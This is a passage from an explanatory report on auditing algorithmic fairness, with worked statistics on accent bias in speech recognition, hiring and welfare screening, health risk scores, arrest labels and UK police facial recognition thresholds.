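The largest version was the most accurate overall but the least accurate for Indian accents. About half of its errors on those recordings were words that nobody had spoken. It sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, and it turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". It rarely added words when the speaker had an American or Canadian accent. A company that upgraded to this version because of its overall accuracy would have made its service worse for Indian speakers.

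Testing only on clean recordings can also miss gaps between groups. When the researchers inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the small version's error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its previous level, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. Blanking out 30% of the audio narrowed the relative gaps between ethnic groups with every system, but only because the systems no longer transcribed anyone's speech well.

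Many developers expect larger systems and more data to close the gaps eventually. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation on 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. They used eight sets of recordings that were not part of the developers' own evaluations. In each set, they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

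The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the set with Irish English, it widened again with the latest releases, and the newest system's gap matched the average for the whole period. Some changes from one system to the next were large. On one set of sentences, the error rate for people whose first language was Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda, rose by 65 points.

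These results are strong evidence that progress has been uneven, but weaker evidence that gaps have stopped shrinking. With only 16 systems, a moderate downward trend could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The systems also came from different developers with different aims, so a newer one didn't necessarily replace an older one. Meta's MMS, for example, the system that did badly with Nkore speakers, was meant to cover many more languages. Choosing the worst accent in each set also makes the gap larger than a typical speaker would experience.

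Metzger and colleagues suggest that developers' own tests help explain the pattern. Only 12 of 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports used test data designed to cover a variety of accents. Developers would quickly notice if a new system did worse with standard American English, but they could unknowingly release one that did worse with other accents.

### Models that answer spoken questions

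Some newer models respond to speech with advice or a judgment instead of a transcript. These replies often have no single right answer, so auditors compare replies across accents. *VIBE* (2026) found differences in two separate collections of recordings, and the models' ranking from most to least biased was similar in both. In the second collection, the differences were largest when models gave advice and smallest when they reviewed job candidates. That collection had only 24 speakers, so an odd result may reflect one person's voice instead of an accent, however many recordings that person made.

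*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that models were about equally polite to everyone but not equally helpful. One model was most helpful to speakers with southern British accents and least helpful to those with eastern European accents. The evidence is mixed, however, because no accent differed significantly from standard American English when an AI judge picked the best and worst replies in each group.

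### The four-fifths rule and pymetrics

Audits of hiring usually compare selection rates. American regulators use the four-fifths rule, from guidelines published in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group, the employer may face an investigation for adverse impact. The difference must also be statistically significant. Auditors commonly test this by calculating

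z = difference in selection rates / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the selection rate for the two groups together and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96.

Suppose an employer selects 60% of 300 white applicants and 45% of 40 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.8, so the test doesn't find adverse impact. If the employer had selected 45% of 400 Black applicants, the ratio would be the same, but z would be 3.9. The smaller a group is, the larger the gap in selection rates has to be before the test detects it.

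*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of this kind, covers 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, which the company pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the relevant role from random people in the pymetrics database, though some positions shared a model. The model scored each applicant, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers usually rejected the rest without further review.

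With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold in American guidelines, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar results. But the guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions they could test. Those positions received about 26% of applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.32% of positions, which received 15% of applications from Asian applicants.

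Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide racial disparities. For example, a tool might recommend 70 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. Across both jobs, it recommends half of each group, yet in finance it recommends Black applicants at only 0.6 times the rate of white applicants.

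Complete reversals like this were probably not the main cause at pymetrics, because white applicants faced adverse impact in only 0.5% of positions. A simpler explanation is that ratios varied around an average somewhat below 1, and some fell below 0.8. Pooling can also create a false disparity. If Black applicants applied more often for jobs where few people of any race succeed, their pooled success rate would be lower even if every group had the same success rate within each job.

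The researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of the positions they tested. Correcting for the number of positions tested lowered this to 10.62%, which is a cautious figure. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not reported theirs. They think this led them to underestimate the problem.

Auditors can't infer accuracy from selection rates, even when the rates are measured perfectly. Hardt, Price and Srebro pointed out about demographic parity that a system can select carelessly in one group and still produce equal rates, or select accurately and produce unequal ones. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need to know who would have done the job well. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of the models' validity, so their results don't directly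 test any of the three claims about accuracy. Adverse impact alone also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

The study also found that, among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if each decision had been independent. One reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days. A group's average error doesn't show whether mistakes are spread among its members or repeatedly affect the same few.

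New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. But an example in the city's guidance appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers, which could hide the disparities that the pymetrics study found. In an earlier review, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that only 5% of the employers they covered had posted audit reports, and that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios.

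### Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of a public service in which people make many of the decisions. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, matches job seekers with vacancies. An employee turns the employer's requirements into search terms, enters them into a commercial platform called TalentClue, and chooses a shortlist from the candidates it returns. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

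Overall, outcomes for men and women did not differ significantly. But for mid-salary jobs, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the rate for men, and for women aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. Both ratios are just below the threshold of 0.8, and Galdón-Clavell advises caution with results so close to that threshold. The difference between men's and women's rates for mid-salary jobs is highly significant, but this does not establish that the true ratio was below 0.8. European law has no fixed threshold of this kind.

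Non-binary candidates had the lowest ratio, 0.295, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 285 cases. Twenty-four percent of the records did not state a gender. The gap in shortlisting between men and women fell from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the service.

People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appeared in the records. The audit found this by comparing the candidates with official statistics on the city's workers. Comparing error rates or selection rates among the candidates could not have revealed that older workers were missing.

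As with pymetrics, nobody could calculate accuracy. The records did not include candidates' skills or experience, and the agency did not systematically track what happened to candidates after it sent their names to employers. It also kept no record of the candidates that TalentClue left out of its search results, so it could not check whether the platform had overlooked suitable women.

### Causes and remedies

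The agency could not see how TalentClue ranked candidates. The platform's ranking, the employees' choice of search terms and their final selections could each have caused the gap in mid-salary jobs, and the audit did not establish which was responsible. It also had no data on qualifications, so it could not show whether women and men with the same qualifications had different chances.

Speech audits provide better clues about what causes errors, because researchers can examine the recordings. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems on speakers from four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest. They linked the errors to differences in pronunciation, especially of vowels, with the strongest effects for African American speakers. This suggests that training on more varied pronunciation would help,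 but the researchers did not test this by retraining the systems.

Comparing machines with people can show whether better accuracy is possible. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) found that the accuracy of Apple's Siri and Google Assistant varied with speakers' first language, while five human experts who transcribed some of the speech showed no such bias. If the experts could understand every group equally well, the recordings must have contained enough information to do so. Developers could then reduce the systems' gap, and it would be false that each group already gets the best attainable accuracy. However, five experts are a small sample, and they may understand unfamiliar accents better than most people do.

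Comparing existing systems with one another is less informative. Ginjala and colleagues attribute differences in accent bias mainly to how much a system compresses the audio before turning it into words. Among three systems of similar size, the one that compressed most had the largest relative gap between accents, but a smaller gap between ethnic groups than the one that compressed least. The systems also came from different companies and differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression.

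An audit is even less able to show what closing a gap would do. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have been recommended if Black applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group. Employers might have rejected many of these applications later, and nobody knows how well the people they hired would have performed.

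The study does not show that pymetrics made hiring less fair than it would otherwise have been, although Stanford HAI concludes in its summary that such tools increase racial bias. Showing this would require comparing hiring with the tool to how the same employers chose applicants without it. An employer could make this comparison by randomly assigning vacancies to either the existing model or a different method, then tracking the people it hired.

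## Studies of wrong outcomes and unrepresentative samples

Auditors who check predictions against recorded outcomes can still be misled, because the records may be wrong. If the records are wrong more often for one group, a system can appear equally accurate for every group and still serve that group badly.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to find patients who need extra care. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 300 of whom need the care. The records are correct for group A. In group B, doctors never diagnosed 100 of the 300, so the records list those 100 as healthy. The model flags only 10 of them.

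| | Group A | Group B, by the records | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| In need and flagged | 250 | 150 | 160 |
| In need but missed | 50 | 50 | 140 |
| Flagged without need | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Not in need and not flagged | 650 | 750 | 660 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| False negative rate | 17% | 25% | 47% |

An auditor would report 90% accuracy for both groups, even though the model misses nearly half of the people in group B who need care. This pattern is likely, because a model trained on doctors' records learns to miss the same people the doctors missed.

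Wrong records can also create a false gap in accuracy between groups. Petersen and colleagues point out that random labelling errors raise a model's measured error even when its predictions are right. They cite research on chest X-rays that found the most labelling errors among the oldest patients. If a model is right about 95% of older patients but 10% of their labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy for them is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%.

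### A health algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a misleading outcome. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. They apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The researchers studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

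At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm didn't use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, using cost as a stand-in for need, and it predicted cost well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system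 and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so this increase isn't a forecast of what a better model would do.

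The researchers therefore trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Share who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
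| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict and reasonably well on the others. The share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one model as with another, but a developer who compared only overall performance might have considered the models interchangeable.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

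The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a combination of cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. People who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the original gap may have been even larger than these counts show.

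*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, now gives cost, when used as a stand-in for need, as an example of a label that dataset documentation should describe. Obermeyer returned to the subject in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode about the health care industry's progress since the study.

The claim about the best attainable accuracy is incomplete unless it specifies which outcome is being predicted. In this case, even the best possible predictions of cost would have sent too few Black patients to the programme.

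### Arrests as a record of crime

Arrest records cause a similar problem for courts. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 50% of the reoffenders in one group and 30% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 20% and 12%. An auditor who trusted the records would conclude that the impossibility theorems rule out satisfying all the fairness criteria at once, although the true base rates are equal.

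Whether arrests exaggerate crime by Black people depends on the offence. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may devote fewer resources to less serious crimes against Black victims, or that Black communities with a history of mistreatment may cooperate less with the police. But for drug and traffic offences, there is ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest.

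These data cover only crimes known to the police that involved one offender and one victim, so they can't show the true rate of offending. But they make Cofone's point about biased arrest records harder to act on, because a correction that suits drug offences could worsen predictions of assault.

More information can also make such predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the police catch one offence in two there and one in five elsewhere, two arrests suggest about four past offences for the person who lives there and ten for the other. The first person is probably less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested. In that case, adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions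 of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

Their general advice is to leave out a variable if, among people who are alike on the model's other variables, it is linked to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the opposite direction. A developer can measure the first link but usually has to make an assumption about the second. If the records contain only random errors, extra variables still help. Whether the usual remedy for poor minority predictions, collecting more informative data, works therefore depends on what is wrong with the recorded outcome.

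### Outcomes known only for some people

Even when the recorded outcomes are correct, many people's outcomes may be missing. A court can't learn whether someone in jail would have offended if released, and a bank can't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone sees.

Suppose a bank has 200 majority and 200 minority applicants, and 140 in each group would repay a loan. In the past, the bank's officers were stricter with minority applicants.

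| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 180 | 100 |
| Approved and repaid | 135 | 90 |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy of predicting repayment for everyone, among approved applicants | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the same prediction among all applicants | 70% | 70% |

Because the officers held minority applicants to a stricter standard, an auditor who checked only past borrowers would think the prediction worked much better for the minority. The stricter standard accounts for the entire gap. Without the outcomes of rejected applicants, the auditor can conclude only that accuracy lies between 67.5% and 77.5% for the majority and between 45% and 95% for the minority. The more applicants an institution has rejected from a group, the less anyone can know about how well a new model would serve that group.

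*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a prediction system only on people whose outcomes are known can be highly misleading, especially for fairness measures. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites lending research that found such tests systematically misrepresent both accuracy and fairness for all applicants as a whole.

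One response is to estimate the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does this with a second model and examines how that model's errors distort the measured gap between groups. D'Amour's *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) describes new statistical methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating a system with data from the decisions it is meant to improve. A bank could also approve a random few of the applicants it would normally reject and see who repays, but courts would find it much harder to justify an experiment that released people they consider dangerous.

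### Fairness constraints that raise true accuracy

Cofone suggested that a fairness method might fit biased records worse but predict the true outcomes better. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that requiring equal true positive rates across groups, known as equal opportunity, can have this effect.

Suppose an employer's best possible rule accepts half of each group and is correct for 90% of the people in each. The minority makes up 20% of the applicants. The records are correct for the majority, but a biased manager has marked 60% of the qualified minority applicants as unqualified. Among the minority applicants whom the best rule would accept, 90% are qualified, but only 36% are recorded as qualified. A model that fits the records will therefore reject all of these applicants.

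| Rule for minority applicants | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 80% | 50% |
| Use the best rule | 66% | 90% |

Under equal opportunity, an employer who rejects every minority applicant must also reject every majority applicant, which would cause many errors in the larger group. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased records. It accepts 90% of the applicants recorded as qualified in each group, because the manager was equally likely to make an error about any qualified minority applicant. It also fits the records better than any other rule that satisfies equal opportunity, so training with the constraint finds it.

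Blum and Stangl's theorem covers mislabelled people, people missing from the data, and both together. The method works however many qualified minority members are mislabelled or missing, as long as some remain correctly labelled, the minority is no more than a quarter of the population, and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The most accurate classifier must accept the same share of each group and make errors at the same rate in both, spread evenly, so the groups must have equal base rates. The majority's records must be correct, the bias must affect qualified minority members at random, and the developer must have unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any population, but still assumes that the most accurate classifier is fair.

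Other constraints are less reliable. Equalized odds rules out the best rule in the example because that rule appears to have a false positive rate of 40% for the minority and 10% for the majority. Most of the minority's apparent false positives are qualified people whom the manager mislabelled. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, which fails when qualified people are missing from the data, but it would work here because mislabelling doesn't change who is in the data and the best rule accepts half of each group.

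A developer can't tell from the records alone whether to use the equal opportunity constraint, because the same records could come from a biased manager or from a correct one if fewer minority applicants are qualified. The constraint raises accuracy for minority applicants from 50% to 90% if the manager was biased, but lowers it from 80% to 66% if the manager was right.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested the idea by simulation, so that they knew the true labels. They made those labels independent of group membership, an assumption known as "we're all equal", and then added bias. They designed their fair models to equalize selection rates. The fairer models sometimes looked less accurate than an ordinary one when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

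The researchers also treated the outcomes in the COMPAS data as true and added bias to them. The groups' base rates differ in these data, so the assumption of equal base rates fails. The fairness constraint reduced accuracy on the original outcomes when little bias was added, but raised it when enough bias was added.

The simulations also included training samples with too few positive cases from the protected group. Two methods that enforced fairness on these samples overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A third method, which enforced equal selection rates on a large set of people without labels, remained fair and more accurate than ordinary training. This result depends on the researchers' assumption that the unlabelled people were a representative sample. The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper in 2019. Its reviewers valued the ideas but were dissatisfied with the experiments.

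### Why the best possible model performs unequally

Unequal accuracy is hard to interpret even when the records are correct and the sample is representative. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, to describe how groups can differ. In some graphs a person's features affect the outcome, as smoking affects the risk of cancer, and in others the outcome affects the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The table gives the four simplest cases, with medical examples.

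| Graph | Direction | How the groups differ | Example | What explains a gap in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features affect outcome | Different features, but the same risk for people with the same features | One group is older | Features |
| Outcome shift | Features affect outcome | Same features, but different risks | One group faces an unrecorded hazard | Neither features nor outcome alone |
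| Label shift | Outcome affects features | A disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | An inherited disease | Outcome, if the model ignores group membership |
| Presentation shift | Outcome affects features | A disease is equally common but looks different | Different symptoms of a heart attack | Neither features nor outcome alone |

The ideal model does not have to perform equally well for both groups in any of these cases. Suppose patients have a risk of either 10% or 50%. The best prediction is right for 90% of the low-risk patients and 50% of the high-risk ones. If 80% of the whole population is at low risk, accuracy is 82%. In a group where only 40% are at low risk, it is 66%. A disaggregated evaluation would show a gap of 16 points. A developer with the same information could close that gap only by lowering the higher accuracy.

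Pfohl and colleagues therefore suggest adding a weighted evaluation:

1. Choose a variable that might explain the gap, such as patients' features, their outcomes or their risk scores.
2. For each person in the population, estimate the chance that someone with the same value belongs to the group, and use it as that person's weight.
3. Calculate the model's weighted accuracy for the whole population.
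4. Subtract this from the model's actual accuracy for the group.

Suppose the population has 1,000 people and the group has 100. The group includes 40 of the 800 low-risk patients and 60 of the 200 high-risk patients, so the weights are 0.05 and 0.3. The weighted population then has the group's mix of risks, and accuracy on it is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. If the group's actual accuracy is also 66%, its mix of risks accounts for the whole gap. If the group's accuracy is 58%, the mix leaves 8 points unexplained, and the developer should look for another cause.

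A model can be poor even when the result is zero. If it is equally poor for everyone with certain features, and those features are common in a minority, weighting by features will attribute errors to those features even though more data could have fixed them. Weighting by the risk score has the same weakness as a calibration test, and would not detect the official who ignored white defendants' prior arrests.

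Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Californian census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. When they predicted who earned more than $50,000, differences in features explained much of the variation in performance. When they predicted who had public health insurance, these differences generally did not explain it, and giving the model each person's group improved predictions for nearly every group. An auditor could not have distinguished these cases from the accuracy figures alone.

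### Samples that depend on the outcome

Weighting can't repair a sample that leaves people out because of their outcomes. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the sample includes 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of people with it in one group and 25% in the other. Among people whose true risk is 40%, the outcome then appears in

0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 29%

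of the sampled members of the first group, and in 17% of those in the second. A model that fits the sample perfectly will give these people scores of 0.29 and 0.17, although they have the same risk. Its scores will look perfectly calibrated within both groups, because the test data are missing the same people as the training data.

The damage depends on how people entered the sample. If selection depends only on features that the model uses, an ideal model still works for the whole population. If selection depends only on the outcome, an ideal model that uses group membership misstates the risks, but equally for both groups. If selection depends on both outcome and group, disaggregated and weighted evaluations are both valid only with an assumption about who is missing. Official statistics can sometimes show that a group is absent, as they did for older job seekers in Barcelona, but they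 don't show what would have happened to its members.

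## Case reports from British police and Amsterdam's welfare office

Researchers can stop after measuring a gap between groups, but a police force or welfare office has to decide whether to keep using the system. A report on one such decision can disprove a general claim, such as that high overall accuracy is enough for fairness, and can show what officials gave up and why. It can't establish how common the problem is, and it is weak evidence about causes because several things usually change at once and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

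### Face searches in the Police National Database

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from CCTV or a doorbell camera, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs. They make around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The software, from the company Cognitec, scores how closely each stored photograph resembles the picture and lists those that score above a threshold.

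The full results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly by sex and between Asian, Black and White people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. In the table, a false positive is a search that lists somebody when the person in the picture isn't in the database. A false negative is a search that doesn't list the person in the picture when that person is in the database.

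| Group | False positive rate, threshold 0.8 | False negative rate, threshold 0.8 | False negative rate, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |

With men and women combined, the false positive rate at 0.8 was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers, so its margin of error is about 5 percentage points, but the gap between them and White women is far larger than chance would explain.

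The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's data, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, at least about a tenth of searches for Black women who weren't in the database produced a false match. A high success rate in finding people who are in the database can therefore hide a large disparity in false matches.

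A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the person in the picture. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this effect by adjusting its results to match arrest figures. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.7. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates.

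### Raising the threshold

Police could reduce the disparity by raising the threshold for everyone, which doesn't require them to guess a suspect's ethnicity. Suppose they search for 2,000 Black women and 2,000 White women, and half of each group are in the database. The laboratory's rates would give these numbers of mistakes:

| Threshold | Black women: false matches | Black women: missed matches | White women: false matches | White women: missed matches |
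|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 716 | 3 | 149 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 99 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.85 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 79 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes 87 false matches for Black women but loses 14 true ones. Raising it again to 0.90 removes the last 12 false matches but loses another 79 true ones. The software loses even more true matches for Black men. Of 1,000 Black men in the database, it would miss 11 at a threshold of 0.80, 47 at 0.85 and 170 at 0.90. The highest threshold makes false positive rates equal, at zero, but creates a gap in false negative rates.

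At a threshold of 0.85, the software makes 32 mistakes about White women and 32 about Black women, so it is 98.4% accurate for both groups. All the mistakes about White women are missed matches, but 12 of those about Black women are false positives, which could bring an uninvolved person under suspicion. Equal accuracy has the same weakness here as in the loan example, although the difference in false positives at this threshold was too small for the laboratory to rule out chance.

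The size of the disparity also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. When the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap in false matches shrinks from 567 to 98, but the ratio grows from about 5 to about 100. A newspaper could truthfully report that the software was a hundred times worse for Black women at 0.80, even though it wrongly listed far fewer people at that threshold.

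### The police chiefs' decision

Using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and the council ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council accepted that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but said it had seriously harmed operations.

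The fall in potential matches doesn't show how many suspects the police lost, because some of the missing matches were presumably false ones that the change was meant to remove. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of true matches, but the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear. CCTV images are often less clear, which can lower the scores of true matches, so the real loss may have been greater. To weigh the two harms, the council needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct.

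The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

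The Home Office's main defence is that people check the results. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both review each possible match, and find other evidence before acting on it. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that this safeguard doesn't always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators didn't know the results were "intelligence rather than evidence". Some made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors confirmed that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

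A false match does little harm if an officer always catches it, so these findings make the false positive rate more important. They don't measure how much harm false matches have done. According to the council's documents, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors' report, the government announced plans for new controls. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technologies would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government says only that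 it intends to introduce the legislation.

The announcement also promised forces a replacement algorithm from 2027 that would be "highly accurate and without bias". If it performs as described, police chiefs had to choose between false matches and lost leads partly because the old software was still in use, and the people that software wrongly listed were not getting the best attainable accuracy. But "without bias" is probably too strong. A year earlier, the Home Office had said that the new algorithm could run at settings with no significant variation between groups. In a test of 401 people, a result of no significant variation could still leave a gap like the one at 0.85, where Cognitec's software wrongly matched 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for White women.

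### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid such disparities from the start. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, a caseworker can send a suspicious welfare application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find more errors among those it flagged.

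Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects a score. It used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56.

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the size of the group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this with other measures for the original model. The base rates, false negative rates and accuracy in the table follow from its figures.

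| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (worth investigating) | 47% | 60% |
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| False positive share | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |

Accuracy was nearly equal for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as it was across groups for COMPAS, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. Accuracy was also low. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been right for 60% of them, slightly more often than the model was.

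The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure is also practical, since officials can calculate it by checking only the people the model flags. But it equals (1 − base rate) × false positive rate, so equal shares allow a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. With the base rates in the table, a false positive share of 14% in both groups would mean flagging 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed none.

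### Reweighting and the pilot

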